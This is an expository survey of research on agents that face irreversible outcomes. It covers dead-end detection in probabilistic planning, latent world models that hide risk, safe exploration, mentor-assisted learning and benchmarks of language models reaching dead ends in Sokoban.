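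Steinmetz and colleagues assembled 1,089 problems, including deliveries with limited fuel and simulated attacks on computer networks. In 925 of them, the state graph has no loops. The table shows for how many of these problems each method found the best goal probability within its time and memory limits. The heuristic search is LRTDP, which simulates runs from the start and updates the states along the way:

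| Dead-end test | Value iteration | Heuristic search (LRTDP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 581 |
| Fast estimate of the remaining cost (LM-cut) | 658 | 718 |
| Condensed state graph of limited size | 627 | 661 |
| Condensed state graph that recognises every dead end | 533 | 555 |

Heuristic search solved more problems than value iteration with every test, and also without one. But the choice of test mattered more than the choice of search method. The complete test did worse than no test, because building the condensed graph used more time and memory than it saved. The differences were especially large on the exploding-blocks problems with a limited budget, where value iteration without a test solved 32 of 84 and heuristic search with the fast estimate solved 65.

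On problems that both methods could solve, heuristic search often visited about a tenth as many states, but it was rarely much faster because it updated each state many times. Value iteration failed only when it ran out of time or memory while building the graph. Heuristic search is therefore useful mainly because it can handle larger problems.

When the graph has loops, a search that starts from P = 1 can stop at a wrong solution. FRET, an existing remedy, finds loops in which the agent could stay forever, merges the states of each loop into one, keeps only the actions that lead out, and searches again. At first, almost every action looks equally good, so FRET must examine nearly the whole graph. Steinmetz and colleagues modified FRET to check only the actions in the current policy, and report a 32 per cent gain in coverage on problems with loops.

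Sometimes it is enough to know whether P reaches a threshold. For example, a company may only want to know whether an attacker could reach its customer data with a probability of at least 1 per cent. A program can answer this by keeping a lower and an upper bound on P, and stopping when the lower bound reaches the threshold or the upper bound falls below it.

### When the model predicts only the average

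All these methods need a list of each action's possible outcomes and their probabilities. A robot that works from camera images may instead have a *latent world model*, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after an action. Developers often train it to minimise the squared error of its predictions. If an action has several possible outcomes, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) proves that this average can hide the risk of a dead end.

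In one example, an agent has 50 steps to reach a goal on the other side of a patch of ice. The direct route takes 10 steps, but the ice breaks half the time, and an agent that falls through stays there for the rest of the episode. The expected time is therefore ½ × 10 + ½ × 50 = 30 steps, which is worse than the 20 steps it takes to go around the ice. But averaging the states "crossed safely" and "fell through" gives a state somewhere in between, which doesn't show the fall.

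The proof compares two worlds. With the numbers from the ice example, it works as follows:

1. In the first world, the crossing is safe. Its first step always leads to one particular state, and the agent reaches the goal after 10 steps in total.
2. In the second world, the first step leads to a safe state or a fallen state with equal probability. The average of these two is exactly the state from the first world, so a model that predicts averages is identical in both worlds.
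3. The detour takes 20 steps in either world. Taking it wastes 10 steps in the first world, and crossing wastes 10 on average in the second.
4. A planner that has only the average prediction must cross with the same probability q in both worlds. It wastes 10(1 − q) steps in the first and 10q in the second, which always add up to 10.

In an episode of L steps, if a crossing takes T steps and fails with probability p, the combined waste is at least p(L − T)/2, rounded down. The planner can avoid every fall by always taking the detour, but it can't determine when the detour is necessary. Searching through more plans doesn't help, because the model doesn't contain that information.

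Chowdhury and colleagues built a planner called CoLaP around such a model, which they left unchanged. A second network, trained on recordings the model had not seen, generates eight possible futures for each plan. The planner scores each future by how many steps the agent still needs to reach the goal, and averages the scores. A fall counts as losing the whole episode, even if it happens close to the goal.

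A third network estimates the number of steps by learning a distance that can differ by direction. Training pushes up the distances between randomly chosen states but keeps the distance from each recorded state to the next at or below one step. The recordings contain falls but no escapes, so the distance into the hole stays short while the distance out grows to a maximum. The network learns which outcomes are irreversible without anyone labelling them. Like the estimates of reversibility from experience, it could also treat a fall as irreversible when an escape is possible but missing from the recordings.

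The researchers tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks. In seven of them, a typical crossing of a hazard ended in irreversible failure half the time. The table shows the percentage of 200 attempts that succeeded. The published planner measures only how close the predicted state is to the goal. The planner in the middle column also uses a single prediction but scores it with the new distance:

| Task | Published planner | One prediction, new distance | CoLaP |
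|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can fall through ice | 75.0 | 77.5 | 99.5 |
| Agent can fall at one of two doors | 39.0 | 57.5 | 83.5 |
| Arm can break on a thin patch | 60.5 | 67.5 | 92.0 |
| Arm can break on a wider patch | 57.0 | 69.0 | 90.5 |
| Random pushes, nothing irreversible | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One of two doors is locked | 0.0 | 60.5 | 71.0 |
| Pushed block can fall into a pit | 37.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
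| Pusher can fall into a pit | 46.0 | 36.0 | 50.5 |
| Carried cube can fall into a hole | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 45.4 | 53.6 | 66.8 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because the published planner also differs in how often it replans. Compared with the middle column, CoLaP's success rate was at least 21 percentage points higher on each of the first four tasks. On the last three, policies learned directly from the recordings beat CoLaP, succeeding in 42, 65.5 and 32.5 per cent of attempts. Risk was not the main problem in those tasks, since even with the hazard switched off, the single-prediction planner moved the block to its goal in only 19.5 per cent of attempts and never succeeded with the cube.

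On the first four tasks, the planner needed both the sampled futures and the new distance. With neither, it succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts on average. Sampled futures alone raised this to 62 per cent, the new distance alone to 68, and the two together to 89. Sampling shows that a fall is possible, and the new distance counts it as a failure. When the researchers replaced the new distance with one that had to be equal in both directions, success fell back to 61 per cent. Extra computing time was no substitute, as expected from the proof. On four of the nine tasks, searching through at least 20 times as many plans with a single prediction raised the average only from 60 to 62 per cent, compared with 81 for CoLaP.

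CoLaP can also make a *contingent plan*, in which later actions depend on what the agent observes. In the locked-door task, two doors lead to the goal, each in 10 steps, and one of them is locked at random. An agent that picks the wrong door loses 8 steps, so guessing takes 10 + ½ × 8 = 14 steps on average. A switch shows which door is locked, and visiting it adds 2 steps, for a total of 12. A planner that considers only fixed sequences of actions will never visit the switch, because the detour adds 2 steps to every such sequence. Replanning doesn't solve this, because a replanner would use the information if it came across it but has no reason to look for it.

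Chowdhury and colleagues prove that branching improves a plan only if the agent can observe, before an irreversible outcome occurs, something that changes its best next actions. To test this without errors in the learned model, they gave the planner a perfect simulator. Branching raised success on the locked-door task from 59 to 87 per cent, and the agent visited the switch in 73.5 per cent of attempts instead of never. On the ice, a fall comes without warning, so the agent can't observe anything useful first. With the perfect simulator, the planner reached the goal every time by walking around the ice, with or without branching.

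## Can an agent learn where some mistakes are permanent?

CoLaP learned from recordings in which an agent had fallen that a fall is permanent. An agent that has no such recordings, and no description of what its actions do, must find out by acting, and a single trial can put it in a dead end. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to a state that gives a high reward forever, another leads to a state that gives a low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 points per step, an agent that flips a coin loses half of the available points on average, and no strategy can guarantee a better result. A longer run doesn't help, because the first action determines the reward at every later step.

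### Why most guarantees assume that mistakes can be repaired

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Researchers often measure its success by its *regret*, which is the reward a reference policy, usually the best one, would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero.

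To do this, the agent has to try unfamiliar actions. The well-known algorithm R-MAX encourages it to do so by adding a bonus, equal to the highest possible reward, to every action whose outcome it does not yet know well. This works if the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. If the agent could walk back from Hell in 20 steps, it would lose about 20 points by making the wrong choice, which is 2 per cent of the total over 1,000 steps and 0.002 per cent over a million. If there is no way back, the loss remains a fixed share of the total. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although most physical systems can break.

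Researchers often avoid the problem by resetting the agent to the start at regular intervals. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual interval at 100 to 1,000 steps. A robot arm can practise on a door without help if it learns both to open and to close it. But if it pushes an object out of reach, somebody has to put the object back. When Sharma and colleagues made resets rare, agents did poorly with both standard methods and methods designed for learning without resets, and often got stuck in one part of the state graph.

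An agent does not need full ergodicity. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, consider problems with a single best policy that eventually settles into one set of states. That policy performs equally well in the long run from any starting point if every state is *escapable*, meaning that the agent can leave it and reach that set. If reaching the set is the goal, an escapable state is a live state, so the condition rules out dead ends but allows irreversible actions. Baumann and colleagues also derive fast convergence from this condition, but their result applies to computing a policy for a known Markov decision process. An agent that does not know the state graph cannot check whether its states are escapable.

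Baumann and colleagues also show how a state with no escape can make an average misleading. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1 per cent chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns an average of about 89 points per trip (0.99 × 90), compared with 80 for the safe one. This comparison is correct only if every trip begins with a new robot. A single robot that always takes the direct route makes 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it, earning 8,910 points. On the safe route, it would pass that total on its 112th trip and could continue making deliveries.

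### Exploring only where the agent can return

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed that an agent should explore only with policies from which it can probably get home. The agent starts in a home state with a *belief* β, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work. It explores with a policy π_o until a random time T, when someone recalls it, and then follows a return policy π_r. The exploring policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

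E_β[ P(the agent reaches home | π_o until time T, then π_r) ] ≥ δ.

Here E_β is the average over the agent's belief, and δ is a safety level the user chooses. In an ergodic environment, every exploring policy meets the condition for any δ.

The agent must use the same return policy in every world it considers possible, so the policy is judged by its chance of success averaged over those worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose two bridges lead back from an island and one of them will collapse, but the agent doesn't know which. There is a safe bridge in either case, but the agent has only an even chance of choosing it.

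The agent also cannot rely on average probabilities, for much the same reason that average predictions hid the danger of the ice. Suppose the only door home is either unlocked or locked for good, with equal probability. If the agent averages the two cases, it gives each push a one-half chance of opening the door and concludes that it is certain to get out if it keeps pushing, when its real chance is one half.

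Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a program can check quickly. The program uses average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. In their test worlds, a move that is possible with probability q has a penalty of 2q(1 − q). Suppose a rover can drive down to a square from which the climb back is possible with probability 0.8. The program treats each attempt to climb as succeeding with probability 0.8, which gives an average of 1.25 attempts. Each attempt has a penalty of 0.32, so the program estimates the chance of return as 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6, while the true chance is 0.8. The estimate never exceeds the true chance, but the rover will sometimes avoid a step that is safe enough.

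The program first finds the best return policy, then the exploring policy that is expected to yield the most information within the safety limit. It repeats both calculations after every step, because each new observation can show that a step it had rejected is safe.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data from an area of Mars measuring two kilometres by one. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so many descents were irreversible. The table shows how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps, measured as a reduction in entropy:

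| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No safety condition | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety condition learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so having a safety condition helped exploration. But among the three rovers that had one, the most cautious learned only about a fifth as much as the least cautious. With δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible because the rover could never be certain of a way back. The figures appear to come from one run at each level, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size. A level of 0.70 allows a 30 per cent chance that the rover can't return, a risk that few operators of a real Mars rover would accept.

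Like other rules against irreversible actions, the return condition can forbid steps that leave the goal reachable. For example, it can forbid a rover from studying rocks in a crater it can't drive out of, even if nobody needs the rover back.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, note that Moldovan and Abbeel's method does not guarantee how much the agent will explore. Their own method does, but the agent must know more at the start, namely a small set of safe states and a limit on how quickly safety can change between similar states. For example, if a spot has a safety margin of at least three units, and the margin changes by at most one unit per metre, every spot within three metres is safe. The agent goes to such a spot only if it can also get there and back through safe states. To save time, it checks only the spots suggested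 by another program, which ignores safety.

### An agent that tries everything

An agent that starts without such knowledge faces a more basic obstacle. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that eventually learn to act optimally in every environment a computer program could simulate, including environments whose rules change over time. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. This standard is modest because even a trapped agent can meet it by doing as well as possible within the trap.

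Cohen and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the real environment offers no way of earning almost the maximum forever. They call this the No Heaven assumption. Their proof can be told with the example of jumping off a ledge:

1. Suppose that the agent keeps coming back to the ledge but jumps only n times in its entire existence.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the agent has jumped n + 1 times, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this world, so the agent has to become optimal there too.
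3. The agent never makes the extra jump, so its experience is the same in both worlds, and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, every visit to the ledge is a chance to earn the maximum forever, and the agent passes it up each time. By the No Heaven assumption, it earns less than that. It therefore never becomes optimal in the second world, which contradicts the starting point. An asymptotically optimal agent must keep jumping forever.
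5. If each jump destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving k jumps is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

With ε at one in a thousand, the chance of survival is 37 per cent after 1,000 jumps and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops getting chances to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", since an advanced agent in the real world would normally have the means to destroy itself. The word does not always fit. As they acknowledge, nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself, and the term would also cover an agent whose surroundings someone had made safe.

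The proof depends on the agent having to take the second world seriously for every n. An agent that knows its environment is a state graph of a certain size with fixed rules can rule out the possibility that the millionth jump will differ from all the others. If each action also has only one possible outcome, the agent can learn that outcome from a single trial. But that trial can be fatal, so exploration still isn't safe. An agent that already knows what happens to those who jump doesn't have to try it. The theorem also gives no time limit, so we can't use it to judge whether an agent that runs for a year is in much danger.

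An agent can also survive by giving up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a *Bayesian* agent, which assigns probabilities to possible worlds and maximises its expected reward. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives nothing at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown time, and the agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to this ever happening. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls below 1 per cent. Another trial would then be worth less than 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their theorem.

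### Leaving exploration to a mentor

People usually learn to avoid cliffs because someone warns them. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that seems best or lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because the amount to learn is finite, this probability approaches zero. In the long run, Mentee's expected reward is at least as high as it would be under the mentor's policy.

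The researchers tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that would deduct 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, because it learned where the rewards were and went there. The mentor chose about 7 per cent of Mentee's actions.

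Even so, Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe, because it can still destroy itself by taking an action that it wrongly rates as good. To bound that risk, the agent needs a way to detect when its knowledge does not apply.

### How often does the agent need to ask?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x. As in the formula for long tasks, the chance of getting through T steps is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up. The total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's therefore has to approach zero, whereas the usual guarantees only require the average risk per step to approach zero.

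The agent can apply the mentor's answers elsewhere only if similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization* and define it as

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

In a medical example from the 2025 paper, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, applying the advice for one spot to the other adds at most one percentage point of risk. But if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, size alone is a bad measure of similarity. The same problem arises in Sokoban, where moving a box by one square can make a level unsolvable. The agent does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far the current situation is from earlier ones.

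Similarity between situations is not enough to protect an agent from catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks a mentor about a shrinking share of situations, catastrophe can be almost certain in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid it. They divide the possible situations into many small sections and let the correct action vary from one section to the next without any pattern, so the agent has to guess in every section where it has never asked. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and together they make catastrophe nearly certain.

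The mentor's policy must therefore belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as rules of the form "brake when the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance". Formally, the class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations in which its policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. The situations must also not be concentrated too heavily on a few points. If the class meets a stricter condition, any sequence of situations is allowed.

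Under these assumptions, the agent works as follows:

1. It predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers.
2. It checks whether the mentor has recommended that action in a situation within a distance ε of the current one.
3. If so, it takes the action. If not, it asks and does what the mentor says.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, to improve its predictions.

The random questions limit how many wrong predictions the agent acts on, and the distance check limits the risk that each one adds. If n numbers describe a situation, the 2024 paper bounds the total added risk by a multiple of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions by a multiple of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out logarithms. The 2025 paper uses fewer questions but allows slightly more risk. The table shows how its bounds scale for a run of a million steps, without constants and logarithms:

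| | Bound | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | T^(1/(2n+2)) | 32 | 2 |
| Added risk per wrong action | T^(−1/(n+1)) | 0.1% | 28% |
| Total added risk | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | 3% | 53% |
| Questions | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 32,000 | 534,000 |

T is the planned length of the run. As T grows, both the total risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero, though extremely slowly with ten dimensions. By the same formula, the share of questions would fall to 1 per cent for a planned run of 10⁸ steps when n = 1, and 10⁴⁴ steps when n = 10. An agent with a longer planned run uses a smaller ε from the start, so the guarantee does not mean that a particular agent becomes safer as it goes along.

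The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might do without achieving anything useful. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes in which the agent also has to earn rewards and nobody resets it. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, whereas some earlier definitions of regret compare the two only in the states that the agent reaches. Under those definitions, an agent in Hell has zero regret, because the mentor could do no better there.

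An agent can lose all of its remaining reward in a catastrophe, which is at most one point per step. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret is at most (T + 1) times the bound on total added risk. If that bound shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), regret grows no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the average regret per step approaches zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one. The new result also holds when the agent never sees the same state twice.

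Plaut and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between situations, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, though existing records of the mentor's decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions it has to ask. The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they offer little protection if the mentor is careless.

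### When nobody can answer

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but may lose any amount. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from them. With L = 1, the agent could therefore lose about 99 points in a situation 100 units away.

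If very distant situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. This rules out the many standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once. But caution isn't enough if every situation is far from anything familiar, because the policy might earn 1 point per round there or lose a huge number of points, and the agent can only find out by risking the loss. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a certain distance of familiar situations, and stops acting in any part of that area where the results show that the policy does harm. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret approaches zero.

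The algorithm relies on inaction being safe, which it would not be for a vehicle already speeding towards a wall. The agent also learns nothing from inaction. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action with a known reward and an exploratory one that would reveal how the world works. An agent that always plans for a bad case may choose the safe action, learn nothing from it, and keep choosing it forever because its beliefs never change. If the world is favourable, the agent's regret will then grow in proportion to the number of steps. The paper argues that an agent should be cautious while it is very uncertain and explore more as it learns. But an agent that starts with the safe action may never learn enough to begin exploring more.

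## How often do language models move into dead ends?

A language model that plays Sokoban has an advantage over an agent that learns by trial and error. Its prompt can explain the rules, so it doesn't need to push a box into a corner to find out that the box will stay there. If the model still fails, its plan may have included a push that made the puzzle unsolvable, included an illegal move, or stopped short of the goal. A program can tell these cases apart by replaying the model's moves and using an exact solver to check whether the puzzle can still be solved.

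### Replaying the moves

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models this way in November 2026. Their benchmark, GridProbe, has 225 Sokoban levels with one, two or three boxes. A program built each level backwards, starting with every box on a storage square and pulling boxes away, so every level has a solution. The reference solutions take a median of 19 moves and six pushes.

The models played in two settings. In one, they had to write the whole plan in a single response. In the other, they chose at most three moves at a time and then saw the new board. The table shows how the games ended for three models that received the boards as text. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial models, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

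| Model | Setting | Solved | Dead end | Other failure | Dead ends as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | One response | 149 | 22 | 54 | 29% |
| GPT-6.1 | With feedback | 192 | 31 | 2 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | One response | 180 | 15 | 30 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | With feedback | 189 | 33 | 3 | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | One response | 20 | 82 | 123 | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | With feedback | 73 | 135 | 17 | 89% |

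When models planned in a single response, most failures were plans that ran out of moves, never pushed a box, or contained no readable sequence of moves, rather than dead ends. Feedback removed nearly all of these other failures, but dead ends became more common. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, other failures fell by 27, while solved levels rose by 9 and dead ends by 18. Dead ends probably increased because a plan that stops early has fewer chances to include a push that makes the level unsolvable, whereas a game with feedback continues until the model solves the level, reaches a dead end, or runs out of moves or turns.

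With feedback, GPT-6.1 took a fatal step in 14 per cent of the levels. If every error were fatal, an error rate of about 2.4 per cent per push would produce this figure on a level that needs six pushes.

Most of the fatal pushes were simple mistakes. Of the 22 dead ends in GPT-6.1's single-response plans, 17 had a box on a square from which it could no longer reach any storage square. Seven of these boxes were in a corner and ten were against a wall. A program can list all such squares before the game begins, so checking each push against the list would have caught all 17. In one other case, two boxes blocked each other. In the remaining four, only a full search could prove that the level was lost.

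A model can play badly and still reach few dead ends. MiniCPM-V 4.6, another open-weight model, reached only 5 in its single-response plans, but it never pushed a box in 200 of the 225 levels. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached 46 dead ends when given the boards as images and 82 when given them as text. It often misread the images and failed to reach the boxes, so it had fewer opportunities to push one into a corner.

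### Is the maze easier because the player can turn back?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on 225 mazes without boxes, where the player can reverse every move. The table shows the percentage of text boards that each model solved:

| Model | Sokoban, one response | Sokoban, with feedback | Maze, one response | Maze, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 66.2 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 96.4 |
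| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0 | 84.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 8.9 | 32.4 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Random moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.1 |

All three models did better in the maze, but the two games differ in more than the ability to turn back. The shortest routes through the mazes take 2 to 17 moves, while the Sokoban solutions take 2 to 67. A maze also has at most 64 states, one for each open square on the largest boards, while a Sokoban level with three boxes can have about 2.5 million. Even random moves solve 15 times as many mazes as Sokoban levels in a single response.

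A cleaner comparison would use the same Sokoban levels with and without an undo key. The replays do provide an upper bound on how much the key could help. If GPT-6.1 had recovered from all 31 dead ends it reached when given feedback, and then solved those levels, its score would have risen from 85.3 to 99.1 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the model would first have to notice its mistake.

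Models can also do badly where there are no dead ends. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (February 2026), Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues had models travel from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links. Each of the 549,232 pages could be reached from every other, so a wrong turn never cut off the target. When the shortest route had three or four links, Gemini 3.1 reached the target in 96 per cent of games. When it had seven or eight, the same model succeeded in only 29 per cent, and no other model did better. Players had 30 steps, at least 22 more than the shortest route needed. Ziomek and colleagues found that after a wrong turn, models often went round in loops instead of trying a new route, and used up their steps before they recovered.

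Language models can fail at long plans even when they have almost no choices to make. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and GPT-oss 120B on Sokoban levels that consist of a single straight corridor, with the player at one end, the storage square at the other, and one box between them. The player can push the box only towards the storage square, so no push is fatal. The models' accuracy still declined once a solution needed more than about 25 moves.

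Monti and colleagues suggest that the models miscount the squares. If a model has a small chance of losing count at each step, its chance of giving the right number of moves shrinks exponentially with the length of the corridor. The test also accepted only the shortest solution, so a plan with one push too many would fail, even though under the usual rules the extra push does nothing and the box stays on the storage square. The decline is therefore evidence that the models have trouble with long sequences, but it doesn't measure how often they would make a fatal push.

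### Levels built around a fatal choice

In October 2026, *Train an Imaginative Agent* introduced two sets of Sokoban levels that test whether a model can foresee dead ends. In the "Deadlock" set, some legal pushes make the level unsolvable, but this becomes apparent only later. In the "Structural Fork" set, the player has several legal options, some of which lead to dead ends. Each set has 100 levels with two boxes, 100 with three and 100 with four. The models saw a picture of the starting position and had to give the whole plan without feedback.

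The researchers compared two commercial models with four versions of their own model, Agima, which can produce both text and images. All four versions learned from the same two-box puzzles, but from different kinds of worked example:

- **Moves only.** The examples contain just the moves of a solution.
- **Predicted boards.** The model also draws the board it expects after each move.
- **Rejected pushes.** At some points, the model also tries a different push, draws the result, rejects it and returns to the solution.
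- **Two plans.** The model draws two complete plans and then chooses one.

The table shows the percentage of levels solved with two, three and four boxes:

| Model | Structural Fork | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 / 34 / 7 | 74 / 42 / 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 / 20 / 12 | 44 / 23 / 17 |
| Agima, moves only | 15 / 2 / 1 | 12 / 5 / 1 |
| Agima, predicted boards | 87 / 34 / 22 | 22 / 39 / 27 |
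| Agima, rejected pushes | 84 / 39 / 32 | 30 / 39 / 32 |
| Agima, two plans | 93 / 46 / 22 | 60 / 48 / 24 |

Predicting the board after each move made a large difference in most of the sets. For example, it raised Agima's success on three-box Deadlock levels from 5 to 39 per cent. Comparing two plans helped most on two-box Deadlock levels, where success rose from 22 to 60 per cent, but it made no clear difference with four boxes. The gains from rejected pushes were smaller. With only 100 levels in each group, a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

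These percentages include failures of every kind, so they don't show how often the models pushed a box into a dead end. The number of boxes also isn't a reliable measure of difficulty, since the version with predicted boards solved more Deadlock levels with three boxes than with two.

Training models on examples of fatal pushes may be useful because correct solutions never contain any. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on a solver's solutions to 8,000 Sokoban levels, its success rate on text boards with feedback fell from 32.4 to 18.7 per cent, and the number of dead ends rose from 135 to 159. It also gave an average of 2.76 moves per turn, up from 2.29. During training, the model became better at reproducing the solver's solutions, but its success rate on separate test levels fell from 7 to 3 per cent.

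Agima's "rejected pushes" version, by contrast, was trained on examples that included pushes a solver had confirmed as fatal. About 73 per cent of its training puzzles contained at least one such push. But the two experiments used different models and training methods, so comparing them can't show how much the fatal examples contributed. Agima's "predicted boards" version, also trained only on successful solutions, still did better than the version trained on moves alone.

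### Looking ahead without writing anything down

A model may need to look several steps ahead to see that a move is fatal. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) measured how far ahead models can look when they have to answer immediately. The test used a *star graph*, in which several branches of equal length start from the same point and the goal is at the end of one of them.

Suppose the starting point S has three branches, S–A–B–C, S–D–E–F and S–G–H–I, and the goal is F. The prompt lists the connections between neighbouring points, and the model has to name the first point on the way to the goal, which is D. The three options look the same from S, so the model must trace the connections, for example from F back through E to D. A guess would be right one time in three. An agent that cannot turn back can no longer reach the goal if it first moves to A or G.

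The *depth* of the graph is the number of steps from S to the end of a branch, or three in this example. Xu and colleagues counted a model as able to plan at a given depth if it did reliably better than guessing with at least one number of branches. The table shows the greatest depth each model reached without writing out any intermediate steps:

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
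|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models could handle more branches but only slightly longer ones. Part of the difficulty is learning the method, because a model trained only on final answers gets no credit for tracing part of the route. Models trained directly on graphs of depth six or more never did better than guessing, but some trained on shallower graphs could handle depths of up to eight. When these models failed on deeper graphs, they had often found the correct branch but not traced it all the way back, so they named a later point on it, such as E instead of D.

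The limit largely disappeared when models could write down their steps. After only 20 training updates on examples that traced the route back from the goal, they solved graphs of depth 20, the greatest depth tested. The limit therefore applies to agents that choose an action without reasoning first. It does not explain the fatal pushes by GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in GridProbe, because both models could reason before answering.

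Without written reasoning, a small model can fail to predict the result of even one move. Zhang and colleagues asked the text-only model Qwen3-8B what a single Sokoban move would do, with five possible answers, such as "the player pushes a box" or "a wall blocks the player". It was right 85.7 per cent of the time with reasoning switched on and 22.3 per cent with it off, which is hardly better than guessing.

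### Does the wording matter as much as the structure?

A model might also fail because it has trouble understanding a problem's description, even when the state graph is easy. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi tested this in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026). They gave a language model Blocksworld problems and gradually replaced the names of the *predicates*, the terms that describe a state, such as "clear" or "on-table". The blocks, the possible actions and the shortest plans stayed the same. The model produced a valid plan for 67.5 per cent of the problems with the original names, but for only 40 per cent when every predicate was renamed.

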